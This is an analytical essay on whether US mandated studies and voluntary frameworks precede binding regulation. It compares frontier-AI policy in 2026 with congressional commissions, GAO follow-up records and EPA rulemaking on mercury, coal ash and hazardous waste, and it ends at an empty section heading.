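# Do Mandated Studies and Voluntary Frameworks Lead to Binding Rules? The US Record and Frontier AI

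## What mandated studies, voluntary frameworks and binding rules are

When a new technology or hazard worries the public, the US Congress can regulate it, but it often starts by ordering a study or telling an agency to write voluntary guidance for companies. Supporters see these measures as groundwork that improves any later law, because officials learn how an industry works and companies and agencies settle on a shared vocabulary. Critics say a report or code of conduct makes government look active and relieves the pressure to act, so the law never comes. Past cases can help settle which description fits better, and whether government ends up more able to govern either way.

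Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has raised the question again. Federal review of new frontier models is voluntary under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious bills in Congress that would create a regulator able to block dangerous models. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and Trump as still opposed to regulation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Congress could either keep relying on voluntary cooperation or require developers to test certain models before release.

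### The instruments

A mandated study is a report, assessment or commission that a statute orders, usually with a deadline and a named recipient. In 2018, for example, Congress used the annual defence authorisation act to create the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which delivered its final report to Congress and the president in 2021. The legal duty falls on whoever must write the report. Companies normally have no duties under the provision, and nobody has to act on the findings. Some statutes make the mandate much stronger by adding a forcing clause, a provision that makes something happen by a set date. An agency might have to decide by then whether to regulate, or a default rule might take effect if the agency does nothing.

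A voluntary framework is published guidance, or a set of commitments, that companies can ignore without legal punishment. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes standards, issued the AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. A company using it identifies the risks in an AI system, measures them and then manages them (Gross, 2025, *NIST's AI standards eyed as inspiration for federal regulation*). The guidance is general enough for organisations of very different sizes and leaves most of the detail to them.

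Companies can also make commitments themselves, sometimes at the government's invitation. In September 2026 six developers signed a White House accord on audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* attributes the phrase "morally binding" to Trump and notes that nobody had announced a means of enforcement. The accord is therefore a voluntary framework, whatever its moral weight. In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that the pledges were still voluntary. A deadline becomes a forcing clause only when the law attaches a consequence to missing it.

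Voluntary frameworks are usually published, but not always. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the administration had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. Legislators and courts cannot easily build on an unpublished framework.

A binding rule is a statute, regulation or order whose breach carries a legal penalty or the loss of a legal right. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier AI developers, is an example.

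Soft law means instruments that are not legally binding, such as guidance, codes of conduct and voluntary standards. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, sets out the trade-off between soft law and hard law, which is binding. Officials can write soft law quickly and revise it easily, and the companies it covers often help to draft it. But only reputation and public scrutiny push companies to comply, and outsiders may not be able to tell which ones do. Courts can enforce hard law with penalties, but it is slow to make, and Liu warns that an AI bill can go out of date before it clears committee.

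Hardening is when voluntary text acquires legal force, such as when a government writes it into contracts, audits or statutes. Several states, including Ohio and Utah, have done this through safe harbour laws, which give a company a defence against data breach lawsuits if its security programme follows a recognised standard. Companies do not have to adopt the standard, but those that don't lack this defence.

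A statute often binds only an agency and sets no binding rules for industry. For example, the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014 gave NIST a continuing role in cybersecurity standards but, as Liu points out, kept the standards explicitly voluntary.

### Who can do what

Congress passes the statutes and supplies the money, but it has passed few statutes on AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted hundreds of bills using the term "artificial intelligence" since the Congress that began in 2017, and fewer than 30 that had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those laws were provisions inside spending or defence authorisation acts. None set up broad regulatory authority over AI, and much of the legislation that members proposed from 2023 onwards favoured voluntary guidelines and reports on tests that companies run themselves. Part of the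 reason is probably that a paragraph ordering a report fits easily into a defence bill that has to pass anyway, whereas a proposal for a new regulator has to win a majority on its own.

Agencies can regulate only where a statute lets them, though an old statute may reach further than its drafters intended. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order as a use of export-control law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a licence before any export or transfer of the models, and that the department later authorised their release to specific trusted partners. The law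 firm called the step unprecedented.

Whether the department had the power is debatable. Rozenshtein finds the legal authority plausible and the facts murky. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog is more sceptical. Under the export rules, the question is whether a controlled item has been "released", and the bureau that runs them has said that merely potential access is not release. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed the executive order on voluntary review. Its Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that nothing in the review provisions authorises mandatory licensing of new models. That sentence did not stop Commerce, which was relying on a different source of power. A voluntary framework can therefore precede a binding order without having led to it.

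The president directs agencies through executive orders. An order can command officials, but it can impose duties on private companies only where a statute already gives the president that power. A president can also revoke an order at any time. NOTUS reported that President Biden's October 2023 order on AI included mandatory information-sharing, and technology groups threatened to challenge it. Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. For fifteen months, the federal government had something closer to a binding rule on frontier AI than the voluntary review that came after it, which shows that policy can also move from binding rules toward voluntary ones.

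NIST has no power to regulate the industries it writes guidance for, and that is part of its appeal. "Congress likes NIST because NIST doesn't issue regulations," the legal analyst Thomas Leithauser told Gross. The consultant Patrice Williams-Lindo, whom Gross also interviewed, called NIST's work "often the soft law before the hard law hits". Both remarks can be true, but legislators who value NIST's guidance because it is not regulation may be in no hurry to turn it into regulation.

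A body within NIST tests AI models for the government. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025 and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name most writing about it still uses. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* gives its current name and describes it as industry's main government contact for testing commercial systems.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is an audit agency that works for Congress. It examines how other agencies spend money and run programmes, sometimes at a committee's request and sometimes because a statute requires it. Its reports usually make recommendations, and its staff later check whether the agency acted on them, but GAO cannot make an agency comply. GAO writes many mandated studies itself, and its follow-up work is some of the best evidence of what happened after mandated studies by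 other organisations.

### Telling a precursor from a substitute

A study or framework can have four outcomes. It is a precursor if it helped lawmakers or regulators make a later binding rule, and a substitute if it took the place of a binding rule or delayed one. In partial hardening, which lies between the two, the text gains legal force over some people or for some purposes, while the rest of the industry remains free to ignore it. The standard example is NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which has been mandatory for federal agencies since 2017 but is voluntary for most private companies. Some studies and frameworks have no effect on regulation.

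The difficulty is that different outcomes can look the same from outside. A substitute and a document with no effect both leave the country without a binding rule. A true precursor and a report that merely happened to come first both leave it with one. Five questions help to separate them:

1. Whom does the law bind at the end? The answer may be the whole industry, federal agencies and their contractors, or nobody.
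2. How long did it take to get from the study or framework to the rule?
3. What triggered the change? Candidates include a disaster, a court ruling, an election and a deadline that Congress wrote into the original statute.
4. Did the rule draw on the earlier work? Borrowed definitions, thresholds, data or whole passages are good evidence that it did.
5. What would probably have happened without the study or framework?

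The last of these questions matters most, but documents provide the least direct evidence on it. If a binding bill was close to passing and its opponents cited a new study as a reason to wait, the study looks like a substitute for the bill. If no such bill existed, there was little for the study to replace. It also helps to compare a similar industry or another country that faced the same risk without the voluntary stage.

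In 2012 the Obama administration published the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a set of principles it hoped to see in law. It drafted a bill in 2015, but no member of Congress would sponsor it. Liu correctly treats this as soft law that failed to become binding. But the fate of the 2015 draft doesn't show whether the principles also held back a privacy statute, because that depends on whether Congress would have passed one without them.

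Findings about a fast-moving technology can go out of date before lawmakers act on them. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative proposals in an earlier report by the House's AI task force, according to Duball. No statute ordered that report, so it was not strictly a mandated study, but mandated studies run the same risk.

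A study that leads to no rule may still add to governing capacity, which is the staff, money, legal authority, access to information and continuity that a government needs to make and enforce rules. Liu argues that soft law builds technical capacity among regulators. It may well do so, but the gain can be fragile. The U.S. Department of Commerce said that CAISI would continue to operate within NIST. In November 2026, an Associated Press story carried by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well, and raised concerns about their independence. A testing body can keep its expertise and still lose some of the independence that would make its judgements useful to a regulator.

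### The limits of the cases

The five questions apply to one case at a time, and generalising from the answers is harder. Nobody has compiled a full list of the studies Congress has ordered and the frameworks agencies have written, with a record of what followed each. Historians and legal scholars write about frameworks that made it into law and about spectacular failures, but not about reports that a committee received and filed, so studies and frameworks almost certainly have no effect more often than the literature suggests. The known cases can show how a framework gains legal force and which conditions seem to help, but not how likely the next one is to gain it.

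Comparisons of a few cases also leave several explanations possible. Liu compares the Cybersecurity Framework with the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights and concludes that the first became binding on federal agencies because the executive branch already controlled them through audits and budgets, whereas the second needed a statute to bind private companies. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that frameworks should become binding first where the government is the customer. But Liu grants that privacy was also the more divisive subject, and two cases cannot show which difference mattered more.

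A study or framework can also precede a rule without causing it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, NIST investigated why the World Trade Center buildings collapsed, and Gross credits its reports with changes to building codes. But the attacks prompted both the reports and the code changes, and some changes would surely have come from the shock alone. NIST's work likely explains, at most, which changes the code-writers chose. Causation can even run the other way, when an agency that has already decided to regulate commissions a study to support the decision.

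Finally, the answer to whether a study or framework has led to binding rules can change over time. The Cybersecurity Framework was entirely voluntary in 2016, two years after its release, but a year later federal agencies had to use it. NIST's AI framework is less than four years old, and the executive order on frontier models has been in force for six months.

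## What happens to the studies and commissions Congress orders

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. One of them, section 1535, required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee and report its findings to Congress. Apart from its subject, it is a fairly ordinary order for a study, so it is a good example to examine.

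### The parts of a reporting clause

A reporting clause is the part of a statute that orders a report. It normally specifies who must report, on what, by when and to whom. It can also provide funding and set a consequence for failing to comply, though many clauses do neither.

The full text of the section is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws. The deputy secretary of defence, who co-chairs the committee with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, has the duty to report. The committee also includes eleven other named officials, mostly under secretaries and the second-in-command of each military service, and anyone else the secretary of defence adds. Officials at that level can change Pentagon policy but have little time for study.

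The committee's assignment is very broad. It has to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that approach artificial general intelligence. The statute does not define that term, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The committee also has to forecast how the technology will develop, assess what adversaries might do with it, and work out how commanders could override an AI system.

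The Pentagon had until April 1, 2026, to create the committee, which must meet at least once every three months. The report is due to the congressional defence committees on January 31, 2027. It may have a classified annex, but the deputy secretary must publish the rest. The section expires on December 31, 2027.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that the committee has no staff or budget of its own. Congress set no automatic penalty for a late report, and the Pentagon does not have to tell Congress that the committee exists. Legislators can respond with letters, hearings or a stricter clause in the next defence act, but only if somebody notices the lapse.

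The committee has no known public output, and Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30, 2026, that the Pentagon had created it or that it had met. Its report is not due for another eight weeks, so this does not prove failure. But even a committee set up on time might meet only three or four times before reporting, and Basumallik and colleagues warn that its members could hand the work to subordinates who draft something acceptable and avoid the hard disagreements. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked the defence secretary for a staff briefing within 60 days on plans for the committee.

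The same act contains a better-designed order. Section 1533 creates a Pentagon team to write a standard way of assessing AI models. The Pentagon has to brief the defence committees within 30 days of each major milestone, starting with the team's creation, so legislators can find out early if the work is slipping. The section's weakness is its slow schedule. The assessment method is not due until June 2027, and the assessments are not due until January 2028.

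A related Pentagon body, a working council on responsible AI, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. The division that organises it had filled three of its ten posts, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review of the department's responsible AI programme, recommended that the chief digital and AI officer define the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency. Section 1535 at least makes quarterly meetings a legal duty.

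Other changes at the Pentagon may make the committee harder to follow from outside. One member is the chief digital and AI officer, whose office the Pentagon recently renamed the Super Intelligence Office after a presidential order that agencies use that term for AI. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's website now names only two officials. Another member, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, has described using AI to draft a yearly report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). That approach may suit routine paperwork, but it would be a poor way to run a steering committee, whose value depends on senior officials arguing with each other and reaching decisions.

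The committee grew out of a bill that Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July 2025, published as "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill and the committee both concern what the Pentagon does, and neither replaced a proposal to regulate AI developers.

### Four kinds of study

In an agency report, such as the one due under section 1535, officials describe their own department's work or plans. They know the subject and have access to the records, but they have reason to avoid embarrassing conclusions.

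GAO is independent of the departments it reviews. Its reviews can begin with a statute, a request or a passage in a committee report. The Senate Armed Services Committee prompted the responsible AI review through a report accompanying a defence bill, though such reports have no legal force on their own. According to Legis1, a legislative news service, a law of December 23, 2024, gave GAO 18 months to examine new rules on how agencies track their performance. GAO published its review on the last day allowed, in June 2026, and found that the White House budget office's guidance did not fully address four of the law's requirements.

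The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private, and their studies rely on volunteer experts who try to reach consensus. Congress usually tells an agency to contract with them for a study, so work cannot start until the agency finds the money and signs the contract. The process can be slow. The National AI Initiative Act, enacted in January 2021, called for an Academies study of AI and the workforce. The study appeared in November 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT.

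An independent commission is a temporary body with its own members, staff and budget. Leaders of both parties usually choose the members, who are often former officials and legislators. Commissions cost more than other studies and attract more attention, and they can propose changes that no agency would suggest for itself. But they normally shut down after they report, and nobody is required to follow up on their recommendations.

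### How many reports arrive, and what follows

In 2014, the Washington Post counted 4,291 reports that Congress expected that year from 466 agencies and non-profit organisations. Many were annual reports that legislators had ordered long ago and might no longer want. The reporting system has not changed much since.

The number of reports that arrive late or never is much harder to establish. For decades, each report went to the committees named in its clause, and no office checked deliveries against the full list of required reports. Congress tried to improve tracking in December 2022 with a law that requires agencies to send their mandated reports to a single public website. A missing report can still go unnoticed if the member who asked for it has left Congress or the committee has turned to other work.

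GAO's record is far better documented. Its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* lists 538 requests and new mandates, 671 publications and 1,833 new recommendations for the year. Agencies had carried out 77 percent of GAO's past recommendations, short of the 80 percent target.

| Fiscal year | Past GAO recommendations carried out | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 77% | 4 years |
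| 2021 | 76% | 4 years |
| 2022 | 77% | 4 years |
| 2023 | 75% | 4 years |
| 2024 | 70% | 4 years |
| 2025 | 77% | 5 years |

The recovery in 2025 is mostly the result of a longer measurement window, which GAO extended from four years to five because agencies were taking longer to act. The 2024 and 2025 figures should therefore both cover the recommendations of fiscal 2020, measured a year apart. If so, agencies dealt with another 7 percent of those recommendations in the extra year, and there is no sign that they became more responsive.

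Congress's own record on GAO's advice looks similar over the long run, but progress in any one year is slow. GAO has made more than 1,150 recommendations to Congress since 2000. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported in May 2026 that nearly 80 percent had advanced and 277 remained open. GAO's *Recommendations for Congress* (2026) reports that Congress fully addressed only 11 in the previous year, including one on Medicaid spending from January 2008.

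A rate of about three in four is high for an organisation that cannot compel anyone. GAO directs each recommendation to a particular official, checks on it at least once a year and publishes the result, and the committees that read the result also influence the agency's budget. But the rate covers both small fixes and large reforms. Agencies are slower to carry out GAO's priority recommendations, the unfinished ones it considers most important. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) shows that the State Department had carried out six of the 13 on its April 2025 list by this September.

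The rate is also weak evidence about regulation, since most of GAO's advice concerns how agencies run their own programmes. In the responsible AI review, for example, GAO told the Pentagon to deal with its staffing shortage and asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations. An agency can do nearly everything GAO asks without placing any new duty on private companies.

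### Three commissions

#### The 9/11 Commission

Congress created the 9/11 Commission in November 2002, under pressure from victims' families and after early resistance from the Bush administration. Its ten members, five from each party, unanimously endorsed a report in July 2004 that made 41 recommendations. That December, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created a director of national intelligence. It passed a second act in August 2007, after Democrats had won control of Congress with a promise to carry out the remaining recommendations.

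Assessments of how many of the 9/11 Commission's recommendations were carried out vary by assessor and date. In December 2005 the former commissioners, working as a private group, graded the government on all 41. They gave one A-minus, 12 Bs, nine Cs, 12 Ds and five Fs, and marked two as incomplete. In 2011 a panel at the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, still listed nine as unfinished. One of them asked Congress to consolidate its committees' oversight of homeland security, which would have taken jurisdiction away from some committee chairs.

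Some of the commission's ideas had already circulated for two years. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) describes a private task force at the Markle Foundation, which Baird then led. The task force began in April 2002 and urged intelligence agencies to move from a "need to know" to a "need to share" culture. Agencies were acting on its advice before the commission took up the same theme and Congress put it into law. Baird has an obvious interest in the story, but the dates fit, and they suggest that existing ideas sometimes became law through the commission.

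Congress adopted less of what the commission proposed for private firms. The commission wanted compliance with a national preparedness standard to define the care a company legally owes its employees and the public, but the 2007 act set up a voluntary certification programme instead. Congress was much stricter with aviation, which the government already regulated. The same act required screening of all cargo on passenger aircraft within three years.

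#### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

The defence act of August 2018 created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to propose a strategy against serious cyberattacks. Four of its 14 members were sitting legislators, including both co-chairs, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher. The commission made 82 recommendations in March 2020 and drafted bill text for many of them. About 25 became law in the next defence act, at the start of 2021, including one to create a national cyber director in the White House.

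The commission's members continued its work through a successor project that scores progress every year. The project rated 48 percent of the 82 recommendations as implemented in 2024, but only 35 percent in October 2025. Nearly a quarter of the recommendations it had once considered complete had lost that status, largely because of cuts to staff and budgets at the federal cybersecurity agency and elsewhere. Progress can be lost without a repeal, because an office can remain in statute after most of the people who made it useful have left. A tally of enacted recommendations can therefore overstate what a commission achieved in the long run.

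The commission also wanted new duties for companies. Congress enacted one of the most important in March 2022, requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to the government. By then the SolarWinds hack and the Colonial Pipeline shutdown had made the lack of such a requirement embarrassing. The duty takes effect only through a regulation, and the cybersecurity agency missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it. Two more ambitious proposals, a national privacy law and legal liability for companies that sell products with known, unpatched flaws, had not become law by the time of the 2025 scorecard.

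#### The National Security Commission on AI

The same 2018 act created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Its 15 members included technology executives and former officials. Its final report, in March 2021, ran to more than 700 pages. There is no equally well-known tally of its recommendations, partly because the commission closed that October and many of its proposals were spending targets, which are hard to mark as done or not done.

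The commission's clearest successes were again in government organisation, and some came before its final report. The defence act for fiscal 2021 set up a task force on a shared national computing resource for AI researchers, as the commission had urged. It also allowed the Pentagon to create a steering committee on emerging technology under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Section 1535 closely resembles that provision but makes the AI committee compulsory. Proposals for a digital service academy and a White House technology competitiveness council were not adopted.

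One recommendation did become binding rules for companies, without a new statute. The commission called for tighter controls on exports to China of the equipment used to make advanced chips, and in October 2022 the Commerce Department imposed sweeping controls under a 2018 export law. Many others took part in that debate, so it is unclear how much credit the commission deserves. It never proposed anything comparable for US AI developers. Its job was to help the United States win a technological competition, and few people in 2021 were asking for a regulator of AI models.

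### Why some commissions change policy

In *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), political scientist Jordan Tama examined dozens of national security commissions and argued that they can bring about major change when a crisis has made the status quo hard to defend. A commission then has an advantage over ordinary advocates, because a unanimous report by respected people from both parties gives legislators political cover to support a reform and makes it awkward to oppose one.

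Without a crisis, the government may act on few of the recommendations it receives. In a 2005 article in *International Security*, Amy Zegart collected the recommendations of a dozen studies of US intelligence and counterterrorism conducted between the end of the Cold War and the September 11 attacks. Of 340 recommendations, the government fully carried out 35 and took no action on 268. One of the studies came from the Aspin-Brown Commission, which Baird presents as a successful precedent because it saw the importance of terrorism early. Both accounts can be right, because a commission can identify a threat correctly without changing the agencies that have to meet it.

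In a 2004 article on presidential commissions, Zegart also warned against treating them all as symbolic. Some exist to gather information, others to build public support or help rival factions reach agreement. By that standard, a commission may succeed without producing a law.

The 9/11 Commission fits Tama's account almost perfectly. Proposals for a stronger head of the intelligence agencies were decades old, and Congress acted on one within five months of the report. The Solarium Commission fits less well, because it had no cyber disaster to point to in 2020, and its report came out the same week the World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a pandemic. It succeeded anyway, probably because members of Congress had helped write the recommendations and could insert them into a defence bill that had to pass. The AI commission used the same route for its early proposals.

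The comparison suggests a narrower version of Tama's claim. Recommendations to create an office or a task force can pass without a crisis if they have sponsors in Congress and a bill that can include them. Recommendations that impose costs on private firms seem to need a crisis, an industry that government already regulates, or an agency with the power to act alone. Three well-known commissions, all on national security, are little evidence for a general rule, but the two kinds of recommendation fared very differently.

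Colton Campbell's *Discharging Congress* (2002) finds that legislators create commissions to get expertise and relieve an excessive workload, but also to avoid blame for unpopular choices. A commission lets a member respond to a problem without taking a position on it, and the public may have lost interest by the time the report arrives.

A wish to avoid acting does not explain the 9/11 Commission's creation well, since families and legislators forced it on a reluctant administration. It does help explain which recommendations stalled, as Congress reorganised the intelligence agencies but left its own committees largely alone. Avoidance is also a weak explanation for the AI commission, because in 2018 Congress had no serious bill to regulate advanced AI that a study could have displaced. The Solarium Commission is closer to the opposite of avoidance, because sitting legislators signed its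 proposals and then had to defend them to colleagues.

Members of Congress can sometimes avoid blame and still let a decision go ahead. They hated voting to close military bases in their districts, so a 1990 law had an independent commission draw up a list. If the president approved the list, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting all of them together. Congress never blocked a list. Members could complain about the result, but hundreds of bases still closed or shrank because the law had already settled what would happen if Congress did nothing.

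## Studies that a statute ties to a decision on regulation

Congress has sometimes applied a device like the one in the base-closure law to studies. It orders a study, tells the agency what question it must decide afterwards, and occasionally specifies what happens if the agency never decides. Some of the longest-running examples of these forcing clauses are in environmental law, and three cases involving the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) show how much the outcome depends on the wording.

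### Mercury from power plants

Coal contains traces of mercury, which power plants release when they burn the coal. The mercury settles into water and builds up in fish. If a pregnant woman eats a lot of these fish, the mercury can harm her fetus's developing brain.

By 1990 Congress was frustrated with EPA's slow regulation of toxic air pollutants. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2023) quotes a House report's criticism that the agency had regulated only seven of them in 20 years. That year's Clean Air Act amendments listed 189 pollutants and required EPA to limit emissions from every major industrial source, without first proving that each one was dangerous.

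Power plants were the exception. The same amendments created an acid rain programme that would probably also cut their toxic emissions, so Congress told EPA to study the hazards that would remain, and then to regulate the plants if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary".

The study was due in November 1993, and EPA finished it in February 1998. It identified mercury as the pollutant of greatest concern and found that plants had many ways to control their emissions. Congress then ordered another study, from the National Academy of Sciences, on how much mercury people can safely consume. The accompanying conference report said EPA should wait for the results before deciding whether to regulate. The clause set no date for the decision, but a legal settlement with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, did. In December 2000 EPA found that regulation was appropriate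 and necessary.

The next administration reversed the finding in 2005 and issued a different mercury rule under another part of the act. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears most challenges to EPA rules, struck down both actions because the 2000 finding had put power plants on the list of sources that EPA must regulate, and the agency had not followed the act's procedure for removing them. Health and environmental groups then sued over the missing limits, and EPA agreed to a court-supervised schedule. It published the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards in February 2012.

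In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that EPA should have considered cost before finding regulation appropriate. EPA had studied the health hazards for years but had declared cost irrelevant to that finding. It had estimated that the rule would cost power plants $9.6 billion a year, while the benefits it could quantify from cutting toxic pollutants came to $4 million to $6 million. The same equipment also removes fine particles and sulphur dioxide, and counting those reductions raised the benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion. The dissenting justices argued that EPA had taken cost into account later, when it set the limits.

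The D.C. Circuit left the standards in force while EPA reconsidered. EPA reaffirmed its finding in 2016, reversed it in 2020 and reaffirmed it again in 2023. The 2020 reversal did not lift the limits, because power plants were still on the list. By then much of the industry no longer wanted a repeal. In a July 2018 letter, included in a timeline by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, the Edison Electric Institute, a utility trade group, and others asked EPA to leave the standards alone because all the plants had already complied. Nobody challenged the 2023 finding in court.

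The current dispute is about EPA's 2024 tightening of the standards. President Trump exempted most of the affected plants from the stricter standards until July 2029, and EPA repealed the 2024 changes in February 2026. According to *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards* (Hart-Curran, 2026), EPA now reasons that where the remaining cancer risk is low, tighter limits are necessary only if they are cheap. EPA projects that the repeal will raise mercury emissions by 23 percent in 2030. States and non-profit groups have challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit. The 2012 limits remain in force.

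Those limits appear to have worked. Power plants' mercury emissions fell by 86 percent between 2010 and 2017, though changes in the electricity market also contributed. EPA later concluded that it had greatly overestimated the cost, because plants installed fewer controls than it expected and paid less for them.

EPA's finding and the 2012 rule both drew on the study, so it was a precursor to regulation. But in 1990 it also took the place of the direct mandate that Congress imposed on other industries. EPA had set limits for nearly all of those industries by 2004, so studying first seems to have delayed limits on utilities by about eight years. That estimate is rough, since utilities might well have fought a direct mandate just as hard.

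### Coal ash

Burning coal also leaves ash and sludge that contain arsenic, lead and other toxic metals. US power plants produced about 136 million tons of this waste in 2008, and most plants stored at least some of it on site, in landfills or ponds.

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 required EPA to regulate hazardous waste from its creation to its disposal. In October 1980, a month before the first regulations took effect, Congress passed an amendment sponsored by Representative Tom Bevill of Alabama. The amendment exempted coal ash from the hazardous-waste rules until EPA had studied the risks and decided whether to regulate it. The study was due within two years and the decision six months after that, but the exemption had no end date, so utilities stayed exempt if EPA was late.

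EPA missed the October 1982 deadline, according to Roll Call's *The 40-Year Saga of The EPA's Coal-Ash Rule* (2015). In 1988 the agency reported on ash that plants kept separate from their other wastes. In 1993, after a lawsuit over the delay, it decided to keep that ash exempt. It reported on the remaining wastes in March 1999, more than sixteen years late.

In May 2000 EPA decided that coal ash did not need hazardous-waste regulation but did need national standards under the part of the act that covers ordinary waste, partly because state rules were inconsistent. It then proposed no standards for a decade. *Managing Coal Combustion Waste (CCW)* (Luther 2010) describes surveys, reports and data-gathering during those years, but no draft rule.

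On December 22, 2008, an ash pond at the Tennessee Valley Authority's power plant in Kingston, Tennessee, gave way and released 1.1 billion gallons of slurry, which covered more than 300 acres and spilled into two rivers. The authority expected the clean-up to cost about $1.2 billion. Eleven weeks after the spill, EPA announced that it would propose regulations by the end of 2009. It published the proposal in June 2010, and environmental groups sued in 2012 to force it to finish the rule. EPA signed the final rule in December 2014, on the deadline in the resulting court schedule, and published it in April 2015.

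Kingston clearly triggered the rule, but the earlier work influenced its contents. EPA chose to regulate ash as ordinary waste, as it had proposed in 2000. It also put off a final answer on whether the ash should count as hazardous, the question Congress had asked in 1980.

The rule has changed several times since. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit found it too weak on unlined ponds and on old ponds at closed plants. EPA extended the rule to the closed plants in 2024. EPA then delayed some of the 2024 requirements in February 2026 and proposed to weaken others in April, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Coal Ash Rule* (2017), a timeline updated to June 2026.

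For most of its history, the coal ash study was a substitute for regulation. Without it, EPA would probably have adopted something lighter than full hazardous-waste regulation, because in 1978 it had proposed lighter requirements for this kind of high-volume waste. Even those would have come decades before the 2015 rule.

### Hazardous waste

In 1984 Congress took the opposite approach to hazardous waste in landfills. EPA had been slow to write regulations under the 1976 act, and many members said at hearings that the agency was unable or unwilling to do its job. The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments, which President Reagan signed on November 8, banned putting untreated hazardous waste in the ground. The ban would take effect on fixed dates even if EPA did nothing. If EPA set treatment standards in time, companies could still bury waste that met them.

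Lawyers call this kind of default a hammer. The deadline was 24 months for solvents and dioxins and 32 months for a group of wastes that California had already restricted. EPA then had to deal with the remaining wastes in three batches, the last due on May 8, 1990.

EPA signed all five main rules by their deadlines, although the first two batches left out some wastes. Under a milder fallback, companies could bury those wastes until 1990 if they certified that no practical treatment existed. This was still a large improvement for an agency that had met only about 14 percent of its statutory deadlines, according to a 1985 study by two Washington research groups.

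The most likely explanation is that the hammer changed what industry wanted. Without treatment standards, chemical manufacturers and waste companies would have had no legal way to bury much of their waste, so they needed EPA to finish on time. Utilities, by contrast, benefited from each year the coal ash study was late.

The same law also gave EPA six months to set a treatment standard for each waste it newly classified as hazardous after 1984, but no ban followed if it failed to do so. EPA acknowledges in *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program* that it missed these deadlines. After the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, sued, EPA agreed to a new schedule and worked through the backlog in a series of rules in the 1990s.

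The comparison is imperfect because six months is a very short time to write a technical standard, while the deadlines with a hammer allowed between two and five and a half years. EPA also had a head start on the original wastes. When the law was signed, EPA (1984) said it had already begun a programme to ban wastes that could not safely go into the ground. But the same agency was writing the same kind of standard in both cases, so the hammer probably explains a good part of the difference.

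| Case | Mandate | Position until EPA acted | First binding federal rule | Years from mandate to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury from power plants | November 1990 | No federal limits on toxic emissions | February 2012 | 21 |
| Coal ash | October 1980 | Exempt from hazardous-waste rules | April 2015 | 34 |
| Hazardous waste in landfills | November 1984 | Ban on untreated waste from fixed dates | November 1986 (last main rule May 1990) | 2 (5½ for the last) |

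### What differed between the cases

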